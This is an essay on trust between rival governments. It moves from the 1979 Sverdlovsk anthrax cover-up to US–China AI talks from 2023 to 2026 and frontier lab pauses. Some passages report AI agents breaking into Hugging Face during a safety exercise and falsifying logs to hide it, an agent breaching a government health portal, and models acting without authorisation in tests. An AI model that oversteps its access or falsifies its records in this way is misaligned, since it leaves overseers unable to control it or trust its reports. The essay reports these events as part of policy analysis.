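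American officials were less impressed. Two days after the first meeting, Einsel (1988) argued in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, a memorandum to the deputy director of central intelligence, that the tour was meant to discredit American charges. He also noted that, by the physicians' own figures, two thirds of the patients were men, nearly all were adults, and no two came from the same household. Because families eat together, this looked more like an accident near a workplace than tainted meat. The physicians attributed the pattern to children eating inspected meat at school and families saving scarce meat for whoever did the heaviest work.

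### What the graves and the wind showed

Meselson finally reached the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and his team returned in August 1993. Local medical officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) so had to reconstruct the epidemic from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government used to compensate families, pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, the names on gravestones, and interviews. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist married to Meselson, directed the interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families.

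Re-examined tissue ruled out anthrax in three people on the list, and the team added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths, close to the number the Soviet physicians had given. The true toll may be higher. *The sepsis model*, a medical review, cites a later estimate of about 250 cases and 100 deaths.

The team knew where 66 patients, including some survivors, had lived and worked. They worked out where each would have been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven would have been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three others lived in it. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, the most distant 50 kilometres away.

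Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from Compound 19 on Monday 2 April. They inferred the date from five men who lived and worked elsewhere but had all attended army reserve classes at a base just south of the compound, starting that day. Airport records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of 2 April, but from that direction in fewer than 2% of reports during the rest of the month. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days after that date.

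The long run of cases had made the meat story believable because textbooks did not account for how long inhaled spores can take to cause illness. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s had already shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks. If everyone inhaled them on 2 April, the longest incubation period among the dead was 43 days.

American intelligence had correctly identified the source but was apparently wrong about much else. A Defense Intelligence Agency pamphlet, which Einsel attached to his memorandum, described a probable explosion, a release of up to 10 kilograms and reports of 1,000 or more cases. The field team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram had escaped, a figure that is still disputed. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, report that a veteran of the American weapons programme and other experts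 "hooted" at the estimate.

### Biopreparat

Compound 19 belonged to the Soviet Ministry of Defence, but much of the weapons work was done elsewhere, under civilian cover. In the early 1970s, as it was signing the Convention, the Soviet Union began moving biological weapons research into civilian institutes under a directorate called Biopreparat. A 1992 memorandum from State Department files, which Wampler and Blanton published, contains accounts from former Soviet citizens involved in the programme. They described using genetic engineering to make germs more effective as weapons, for instance by giving them resistance to antibiotics.

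The best-known defector was Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, who moved to the United States and changed his name to Ken Alibek. He revealed a programme larger than the one American officials had alleged. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. American scientists and officials saw the plant in 1995, so they did not have to rely on his word. His evidence about Sverdlovsk is weaker because he was repeating what colleagues had said, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*.

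In 1989 Meselson told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, no country had stockpiles of biological weapons. He had spent a quarter of a century on the subject and had good contacts in both governments.

Civilian cover also makes it easier for scientists to be sincere. Soviet researchers made an anthrax vaccine strain resistant to several antibiotics so that doctors could use the live vaccine and the drugs together, as Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*. The same technique would help anyone trying to make a germ that doctors could not treat. A junior researcher on such a project could truthfully tell a foreign colleague that she worked on vaccines. The Sverdlovsk outbreak would not have exposed this side of the programme, because Sahl and colleagues found no sign of genetic engineering in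 tissue from two victims.

### Why the physicians told a false story

The Soviet state hid its biological work even from senior officials. When Moscow had to declare the location of Compound 19 under the Convention, the Defence Ministry would not give the coordinates to the Foreign Ministry. Meselson told Statecraft that a Soviet diplomat asked him for them and that he supplied them. Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the outbreak, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

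Olga Yampolskaya, one of the four physicians Meselson met in 1986, had treated victims in intensive care, and she interpreted for him in Moscow. She later co-authored the 1994 paper that disproved the meat story. She could well have believed it at first, because doctors can hardly tell inhaled from swallowed anthrax by the symptoms, and the evidence was inside the victims' chests. Meselson wrote in his 1986 notes that lymph nodes around the lungs were black and dead, as well as those around the intestines, but he also admitted there that he was not a specialist in the disease. In 1992, his team examined tissue from between the lungs and found the damage typical of inhaled anthrax.

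The evidence on how the Soviet representatives were chosen is thinner. The others at the 1986 meeting were a deputy health minister, Pyotr Burgasov, two senior physicians and staff from the Health Ministry. Nobody from Compound 19 attended, nor did the local pathologists who had performed the autopsies. The three men who toured the United States were also from Moscow. They had run the medical response, so they were natural choices, and no document shows that anyone picked them for their ignorance. But the doctors who openly questioned the meat story in the Russian press from 1990 worked in Sverdlovsk.

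Pressure on scientists is even harder to prove. When an American asked Burgasov in 1988 what the military laboratory was for, he said that was a question for the Defence Ministry. He may not have known the answer, or he may have known to avoid the question. The KGB's seizure of the hospital records was probably enough to warn doctors in Sverdlovsk against speaking openly.

Somebody lied, but it's hard to say who. The physicians said that there had been no cases among military personnel, although five of the dead were reservists training at an army base and ten others lived in the two military compounds. They also said that laboratories had found the same strain of anthrax in the feed, the meat and the patients. That result could have been honest, because the feed samples came from farms where animals had died, and spores from the cloud may have contaminated the feed. Burgasov directed the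 response and signed the official report in May 1979, so he had the best chance of learning the truth, but that doesn't prove he learned it. Meselson now suspects that the lie started with the staff of Compound 19, who had strong reason to hide the accident from their own superiors.

Much of what the physicians reported was accurate, including the rough number of deaths, the cluster of cases at a ceramics factory and the dead animals south of the city. These details made the false explanation more convincing in 1988. They were later found to fit the path of the cloud as well.

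### What each side can claim

A realist can fairly say that goodwill helped a false story spread. Meselson's contacts gave the Soviet physicians an audience at the National Academy of Sciences and Johns Hopkins University. The Federation of American Scientists, which published Meselson's article, told its readers that the evidence for American charges of Soviet treaty violations was "largely discredited." Meselson's reputation also helped the story. People had reason to trust his judgement because he had helped to show that an earlier American accusation, that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, was unsubstantiated, although he had learned nothing about Compound 19 from that work.

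The mistake did little damage to American policy, because the Reagan administration never accepted the Soviet account. This is hardly a point in favour of scientific friendship, since the administration was right to discount that account.

The best reply is that similar contacts later helped obtain the evidence that corrected the story. In the 1980s Meselson had looked after a visiting Soviet scientist, Alexei Yablokov, and taken him out for crabs and jazz in Baltimore. Yablokov became Yeltsin's adviser on ecology and health, with orders to find out what had caused the outbreak. He told Meselson he could come if somebody in Sverdlovsk invited him. Meselson telephoned Donald Ellis, an American physicist who had worked there on an academic exchange in 1979, to ask how to reach a colleague from that time. The colleague, who happened to be in Ellis's office, arranged an invitation from the university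 in Sverdlovsk.

Contacts among scientists could not have done this alone. The team arrived after Yeltsin had told President Bush, in February 1992, that the outbreak came from a weapons facility, and after a newspaper had quoted him in May as saying that the KGB had admitted it. The team's evidence was still useful because it did not depend on Yeltsin's word, and in 1998 a Russian general was again denying that the facility was responsible.

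The correction also came 13 years after the deaths, once the government that had hidden the cause was gone. That was too late to help an American president decide in 1988 whether to trust Moscow on biological weapons.

Friendly relations do not explain why the second investigation succeeded where the first had failed, since the meetings of 1986 and 1988 were friendly too. Burgasov at some point even invited Meselson and Guillemin to his country house. In 1986 Meselson saw a hospital office, a classroom, a hotel and the photographs his hosts had chosen. In 1992 and 1993 his team visited graves and homes, studied preserved tissue and got the list of the dead from a local legislator. They got the wind records from an archive in Colorado, where no Russian official could withhold them. Like the seismic stations of 1986, these sources did not require anyone to trust the host. The team still did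 no interviews inside Compound 19, and the paper could not establish what work had gone on there or why the spores escaped.

### Two questions to ask about a scientist

Before relying on a foreign scientist's reassurance, an official should ask what she could know and whether she would be free to say it. Even someone living nearby may not know. Ellis was in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979 and heard nothing about the epidemic until he got home. American officials had treated his hearing nothing as evidence, and it added to Meselson's doubts that there had been an accident.

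The two answers multiply. Suppose that a scientist never lies of her own accord and always reassures her foreign colleagues if her state is trustworthy. If it is exploitative, she would find out with probability *k*, and if she found out, she would be free to warn them with probability *f*. Otherwise she reassures them just the same. An exploitative state therefore produces a reassurance with probability 1 − *kf*. Starting from trust of 0.4, her reassurance raises a government's trust to

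0.4 / [0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − *kf*)].

To reach the threshold of 0.6 from the earlier example, *kf* must be at least 5/9, or about 0.56. A university scientist who is completely free to speak but has only a one-in-ten chance of knowing about a secret programme raises trust to just 0.43. An insider with a nine-in-ten chance of knowing but only a one-in-two chance of being free to speak raises it to 0.55, which is still too low. A scientist with a three-in-four chance of knowing and the same chance of being free to speak just reaches 0.6.

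In 1986 the Moscow clinicians probably had a low *k*, and the staff of Compound 19 had a high *k* but an *f* close to zero. Both were high for Alibek only after he left the country. An exploitative state that lets only its sincere doves travel keeps *kf* near zero.

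## What moved Washington and Beijing on AI, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI at a summit in November 2023, and three years later their officials were preparing another round of talks. Experts from both countries met privately throughout, and their trust in one another may have helped bring the governments together. But the governments may also have been alarmed by the same technology, or each may have wanted something else from the other, such as computer chips or lower tariffs.

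### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

At the first summit, in Woodside, California, Xi Jinping and his foreign minister appeared serious about setting up a channel for AI emergencies, the Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026. The two governments authorised further talks. Their motives are hard to determine because agreeing to talk committed neither side to anything. Fear of AI would have been enough reason for a Chinese leader to agree, but so would wanting another chance to complain about American limits on chip exports.

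The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says this was partly because Washington had sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while Beijing had sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Ryan Hass, a former official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" on a Brookings podcast and blamed poor diplomatic preparation.

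Bargaining best explains the outcome of the Geneva talks. The idea of trading "chips for safety", in which Washington would ease export controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, was already under discussion, and the United States rejected it. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thought that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The fear was reasonable, because China was behind and had a lot to lose if it slowed down and the United States did not. Better preparation would have spared the delegations some embarrassment, but they would still have disagreed about chips.

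Six months later, in Lima, President Biden and Xi did reach an agreement on AI and nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes it as an accord to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, describes it more narrowly, as an agreement on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons. The difference matters because a government could use AI to analyse radar warnings and still leave the decision to fire to a person. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to build on the Lima agreement but considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

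The Lima statement, which Sullivan called "a breaking of the seal", probably required very little trust. Neither president wants a machine to launch his own missiles, whatever the other country does, so neither lost anything by agreeing. According to the newsletter, the Geneva meeting produced the statement. Although that meeting went badly, it may have helped officials find the one point nobody objected to.

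### The lapse of 2025

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they did not seem particularly interested. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li published by China Focus, recounts what followed. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on his first day in office. In February 2025 the United States refused to sign a declaration on AI governance at a summit in Paris, and in September the White House's science adviser told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. American and Chinese officials held no formal talks on AI risks for two years after Geneva.

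Experts kept meeting, and Li argues that research cooperation between the two countries even intensified during this period. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) met in Shanghai in July 2025. In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum, the American organisation that convenes the dialogues, sent researchers to Fudan University to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI.

The end of official talks in 2025 is the closest this history comes to an experiment. The talks stopped because the American government changed, although relations among the experts were at least as good as before. This suggests that trust among experts is not enough to keep governments talking, though expert contact might still be one of several necessary conditions. A government also needs a reason to talk, and in 2025 Washington did not think it had one.

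### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Singer writes that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws experts had missed for decades. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing that May. Sullivan said the administration's attitude had "all changed in the past few weeks".

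The timing is good evidence that alarm moved the two governments. The US president was the same as in 2025, Washington and Beijing were still in the same dispute over chips, and the unofficial dialogues had continued much as before.

The two governments' fears only partly overlapped. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Daniel Remler, who attended the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that some Chinese lab leaders feared they would never catch up. Rival governments need little trust to work together against terrorists, but a government that fears its rival's AI sees more danger in restraining its own.

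At their summit of 13–15 May, the two presidents agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. Bessent ranked the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the meeting's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. The Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman confirmed the agreement on 19 May, but the ministry did not say what the talks would cover (South China Morning Post, 2026). That week Aalok Mehta, director of an AI centre at a Washington think tank, still saw "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI. Trump agreed to the talks anyway, so the change of mind may have been confined to a few people at the top.

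### The September talks

Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months. In the meantime, the risk of runaway AI became much less theoretical. In July, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models (AI programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. By September, Bessent was describing an emergency hotline for major risks such as runaway agents, the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 reported in *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

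Each side was suspicious of the other's motives for wanting to talk. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing its lead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. The Los Angeles Times described a suspicion among Americans that Beijing claims to be behind in order to win concessions. People who held either view would see the rival's willingness to talk as evidence of its position in the race, and hardly as evidence of good faith.

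U.S. and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman cited in the state-run Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead on trade, were in charge, and the same round covered tariff cuts and the creation of a trade council and an investment council. This arrangement would have made it easy to trade concessions on AI for concessions on something else, but there is no public evidence that anyone did. It seems more likely that alarm put AI on the agenda and the trade talks provided the officials and the venue.

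After the presidents met in Washington, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The accounts match closely on the two main results, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, but differ on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text still called it AI. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), China's readout of the presidents' conversation also described the two countries' task more broadly, as jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI.

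Nobody has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear how serious an incident must be to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side explained to Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese commentary account, that time had been very short, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November (玉渊谭天, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

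### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November Bessent set out plans to exchange testing methods, preserve human control, and create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the channel agreed in September was working. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent remotely. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

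The main result on AI is known from a television interview on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) added in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

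Bessent's words leave its scope unclear. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing a target. He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which a general could satisfy by ordering an offensive and leaving every later decision to machines.

Chinese state media reported the meeting in more general terms. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. In his speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also said "we have to watch it". Euronews covered both leaders' positions in *Trump rejects global AI regulation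 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The two governments also disagree about whether the chip rules should be discussed together with the military understanding. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that keeping America's lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rules, and a Chinese trade expert told Global Times that Washington had to address the friction it had created. The rules are weak evidence of American intentions, because a trustworthy United States that wanted a lead as insurance would have been as likely to issue them as an exploitative one. They do show that three years of talks had not persuaded Washington to give up an advantage.

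It is unclear whether the official round promised for November took place. The leaders' conversation on the 19th was a separate event. Around 21 November, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. On the 24th, the Chinese outlet Caixin (财新网) still described it as forthcoming in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting since.

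### Talk, channels and restraint

Official results can be restraint, nonbinding statements, or communication devices, which help governments exchange information but do not limit what they may do. By these definitions, none of the results on record counts as restraint.

| Official result | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023: further talks authorised | Communication device | It led to a meeting and limited nothing |
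| Geneva, May 2024: first official dialogue | Communication device | Officials exchanged views and made no commitments |
| Lima, November 2024: human control of nuclear weapons | Cheap talk | Neither side can inspect the other's command system |
| Beijing, May 2026: agreement to start a dialogue | Communication device | It set up talks without an announced agenda |
| Washington, September 2026: dialogue and incident channel | Communication device | It covers notification only, and nobody has confirmed that the channel works |
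| Shenzhen, November 2026: human involvement in military decisions | Cheap talk | It is unwritten and has no means of checking |

Of the two nonbinding promises, Lima deserves more confidence because each government would want to keep control of its own nuclear weapons anyway. The Shenzhen promise is harder to keep and requires trust, yet it came with the least to support it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. A commander who waits for human approval gives up some of that speed, and may lose a battle if the other side does not wait.

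The incident channel could prevent an accident from destroying trust. Suppose Washington's trust in Beijing, meaning the probability it assigns to Beijing being trustworthy, is 0.7, which is enough for restraint in the running example. Then an agent from a Chinese laboratory breaks into an American hospital network. In a given year, a trustworthy China would cause such an intrusion with probability 0.1, always by accident. An exploitative China would have the same accidents but would also order some attacks, so its probability would be 0.4. Without any explanation, trust falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.12), or about 0.37, and the United States goes back to racing. If China can prove through the channel that the intrusion was an accident, trust stays at 0.7, because accidents are equally likely in both kinds of state.

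The Americans must be able to check the proof, which could be computer logs, because an exploitative government would also call its attack an accident. The channel also could not raise trust that was too low to begin with. If Washington's trust had started at 0.4, it would have been racing before the intrusion and would have kept racing even after proof of an accident.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the channel could work, both governments would have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff. He also thought the channel would last only if it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship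 could bear.

### What the unofficial dialogues did

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began in October 2019 and has held twelve rounds, with delegations of nearly 40 experts, according to Li's essay for China Focus. Private foundations pay for it. Hass and Edelman take part on the American side, and Xiao on the Chinese side. The dialogue's most concrete product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The participants published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026.

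IDAIS is more technical. Since October 2023 it has met at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, researchers from both countries agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including autonomous self-replication and helping to develop weapons. Yao and Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, both attended the 2025 meeting in Shanghai, which dealt with AI systems that deceive people.

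Li believes such work rarely reaches policymakers. In the United States, he writes, the people who attend these dialogues and the people who brief Congress on competition with China belong to largely separate professional circles. Chinese experts are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but leaves Western colleagues unsure whether they are hearing independent analysis or an official message.

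Events in 2024 support his pessimism. Chinese scientists signed the Beijing red lines, which included a warning about AI that copies itself without permission. Two months later in Geneva, Chinese officials dismissed runaway AI as a theoretical worry. Either the scientists' view had not reached the delegation or it had persuaded nobody there. American officials seem to have listened no better. "Laying the Groundwork for US-China AI Dialogue", an article by Hass and Colin Kahl listed in Li's notes, appeared in April 2024, the month before the talks that Hass later described as unprepared.

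If officials had relied on the glossary, one might expect the September texts to use common terms or to define the important ones. But they use different names for the technology and do not define "incident". Li says there is no mechanism for passing the glossary's definitions to the American agency that sets technical standards.

Edelman credits the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than trust. Hass similarly expects official talks to advance where the two sides find they share risks and vulnerabilities. He described the dialogue's own progress as "very jagged", with meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden improvements.

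### The case for the experts

The best case for the dialogues is that they gave officials ideas to use once they were alarmed enough to talk. Edelman, who has worked in government, points out that officials have no time for 100 hours of dialogue or a 50-page study on every question, and rely on outsiders for both. Such help would have mattered in September 2026, when the negotiators were short of time.

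Some of the ideas do match. On 12 May, just before the Beijing summit, Xiao proposed four modest forms of cooperation: technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety, AI crisis exercises, discussions of terminology and risk frameworks, and ways to communicate about incidents. The exercises had no counterpart in what followed, but the governments agreed in September to ways to communicate about incidents. Bessent announced plans for the technical exchanges in November, and Yuyuan Tantian, which had consulted core participants in unofficial talks, listed the classification of risks as a realistic subject for the same round.

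Participants also knew whom to contact. After two years without official talks on AI risks, an American official who wanted to know what Chinese experts meant by "loss of control" could have asked Hass or Edelman, who had been discussing such questions with Tsinghua since 2019. Chinese scholars also helped keep AI risks under discussion in China. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy institute, cited the *International AI Safety Report* and the Mythos model when it argued that the two powers should manage AI risks together.

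This account of influence is plausible, but the timing does not prove it. A senior American official told reporters on 10 May, two days before Xiao's proposals, that the White House wanted a channel for AI. The Los Angeles Times traces the idea of a red telephone to Woodside. Xiao may have been endorsing what officials already intended. The dialogue could also have given them the idea years earlier, in an unpublished briefing.

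Officials could also easily have thought of a hotline themselves. Suppose there was an even chance that the dialogue had influenced them. If they had a 90% chance of adopting a channel under its influence and a 60% chance without it, their adopting one raises the chance of influence to only 60%. An unusual definition copied from the glossary would be much better evidence. If officials had a 50% chance of copying it under the dialogue's influence and a 2% chance without it, finding it in the September texts would raise the chance of influence to about 96%.

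Government records could settle much of this. Successive drafts of the Lima statement and the September texts would show who added each idea and when. Memos from meetings between dialogue participants and officials would show whether the ideas came from outside government. Testimony from officials who opposed the talks would be especially valuable, since they would have no reason to overstate the experts' influence.

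Even all of this might show only that experts had supplied useful ideas. To show that their trust had mattered, a historian would need rarer evidence, such as a memo showing that an American official became more willing to accept a limit because Hass or Edelman had vouched for Beijing's intentions. It would be surprising if either man had done so, given what they say about their dialogue.

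## Frontier lab researchers as carriers of trust

Researchers at frontier labs build frontier models, unlike most of the professors and former officials in the unofficial dialogues, and the labs can stop a training run without asking a legislature. These researchers might therefore carry trust between Washington and Beijing better than university scientists can. To do so, a lab researcher has to know something useful about her own state, be believed by sceptical officials, reach the leaders who decide, be able to commit somebody to what she says, and keep her foreign contacts when relations worsen.

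### What American lab researchers know

Lab researchers can see what a model does before the public knows it exists. Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Mythos in April 2026, while the model was still unreleased, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A university scientist could have suspected such abilities, but only people with access to the model could have tested them.

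A researcher can know a model well without knowing what the government will do or what happens at other companies. Suppose the two countries have agreed to limit training and Beijing's trust in Washington is 0.4. An exploitative Washington would cheat at one of four American labs, chosen at random. A researcher would notice cheating at her own lab with probability 0.9, and would be free to warn Chinese colleagues with probability 0.8. She would therefore warn them with probability ¼ × 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.18, so her reassurance raises Beijing's trust only to about 0.45.

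If one researcher at each of the four labs gave the same reassurance, the chance that somebody would have warned of cheating would rise to 0.72. Beijing's trust would then reach about 0.70, enough for restraint in the running example. But if an exploitative Washington were as likely to cheat at a secret government site as at a lab, all four reassurances would raise trust only to 0.51.

A few lab employees may know a lot about secret government work. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted reports in June 2026 that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. If the reports are right, those engineers know more than their colleagues about how the American state uses AI and are presumably much less free to discuss it, which would put them in the same position as the staff of Compound 19.

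Companies also restrict what their employees may say. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in an open letter that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", as The Hill reported. Six stayed anonymous. Two years later, more than a thousand lab employees signed a public warning. But a general warning reveals no trade secrets, while the facts a foreign lab could check, such as how a new model escaped its test environment, may well be confidential.

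### The employees' letter

The open letter Pacing the Frontier (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research increasingly done by AI systems. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. More than 1,100 tech employees had signed the letter when it appeared on 28 July, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

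OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a tally of 546 signers at Anthropic (9.8% of the staff listed on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google (1.9%).

The letter is more useful as a request for tools that would make trust less necessary, such as ways to detect a forbidden training run early, than as an assurance about either state. It contains no judgement about whether China would hold back if the United States did.

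Employees of the two companies that endorsed the letter probably needed little courage to sign it. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. The signers also wanted different things. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and thinks it could do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. Officials should therefore not count the signatures as a thousand independent opinions that AI needs to slow down.

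The letter's argument fits a trust dilemma better than a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the companies' situation. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that nobody was willing to stop "unilaterally", which leaves open that they would stop together. If they would, better ways to check on one another could change what the companies do. Such checks would help little if each company secretly hoped to keep racing after the others stopped.

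### Access to leaders and influence over them

The heads of frontier labs can reach American leaders much more easily than most scientists. Altman said in July that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. Shultz (2026) noted with little enthusiasm in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that in September Altman was reportedly going to the state dinner for Xi Jinping.

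*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, less than seven weeks after the letter, set out a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access its employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

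Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but President Trump didn't. The next day he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said that "whoever wins AI wins", Chen reported in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. A day later he called efforts to make his administration slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

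On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The external auditor somewhat resembles Amodei's first step, so the labs may have had some influence on the text. But the accord is voluntary, and it limits the companies, not the American state. Two months later Amodei was still asking for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

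Demonstrations seem to have moved the administration more than advice did. Axios credits the disclosure of Mythos with jolting the administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. Soviet and American physicists had a similar effect on members of Congress when they took them to see a seismic station. This time, though, the government responded by taking more control over the models. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. Sy and Hudgins, reporting for PBS, called it "unprecedented" for the administration to force the company to disable a model. Officials who learn from a lab that its model is a powerful weapon may want to keep it.

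### What a company's pause reveals about Washington

Unlike a university, a frontier lab can pause work that matters to a rival state. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. It was responding to its agents' attack on Hugging Face and to signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays. The extra monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

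Anthropic made a similar announcement on 31 August. After its Claude models had acted without authorisation in cybersecurity tests, the company stopped outside testing of that kind and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most but not all of this training had resumed by early September, according to *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported.

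Both companies were repairing faults that had just embarrassed them, so an exploitative company might well have done the same. Anthropic's next pause is harder to dismiss because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. On 30 November he announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the first stage of training its next one from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

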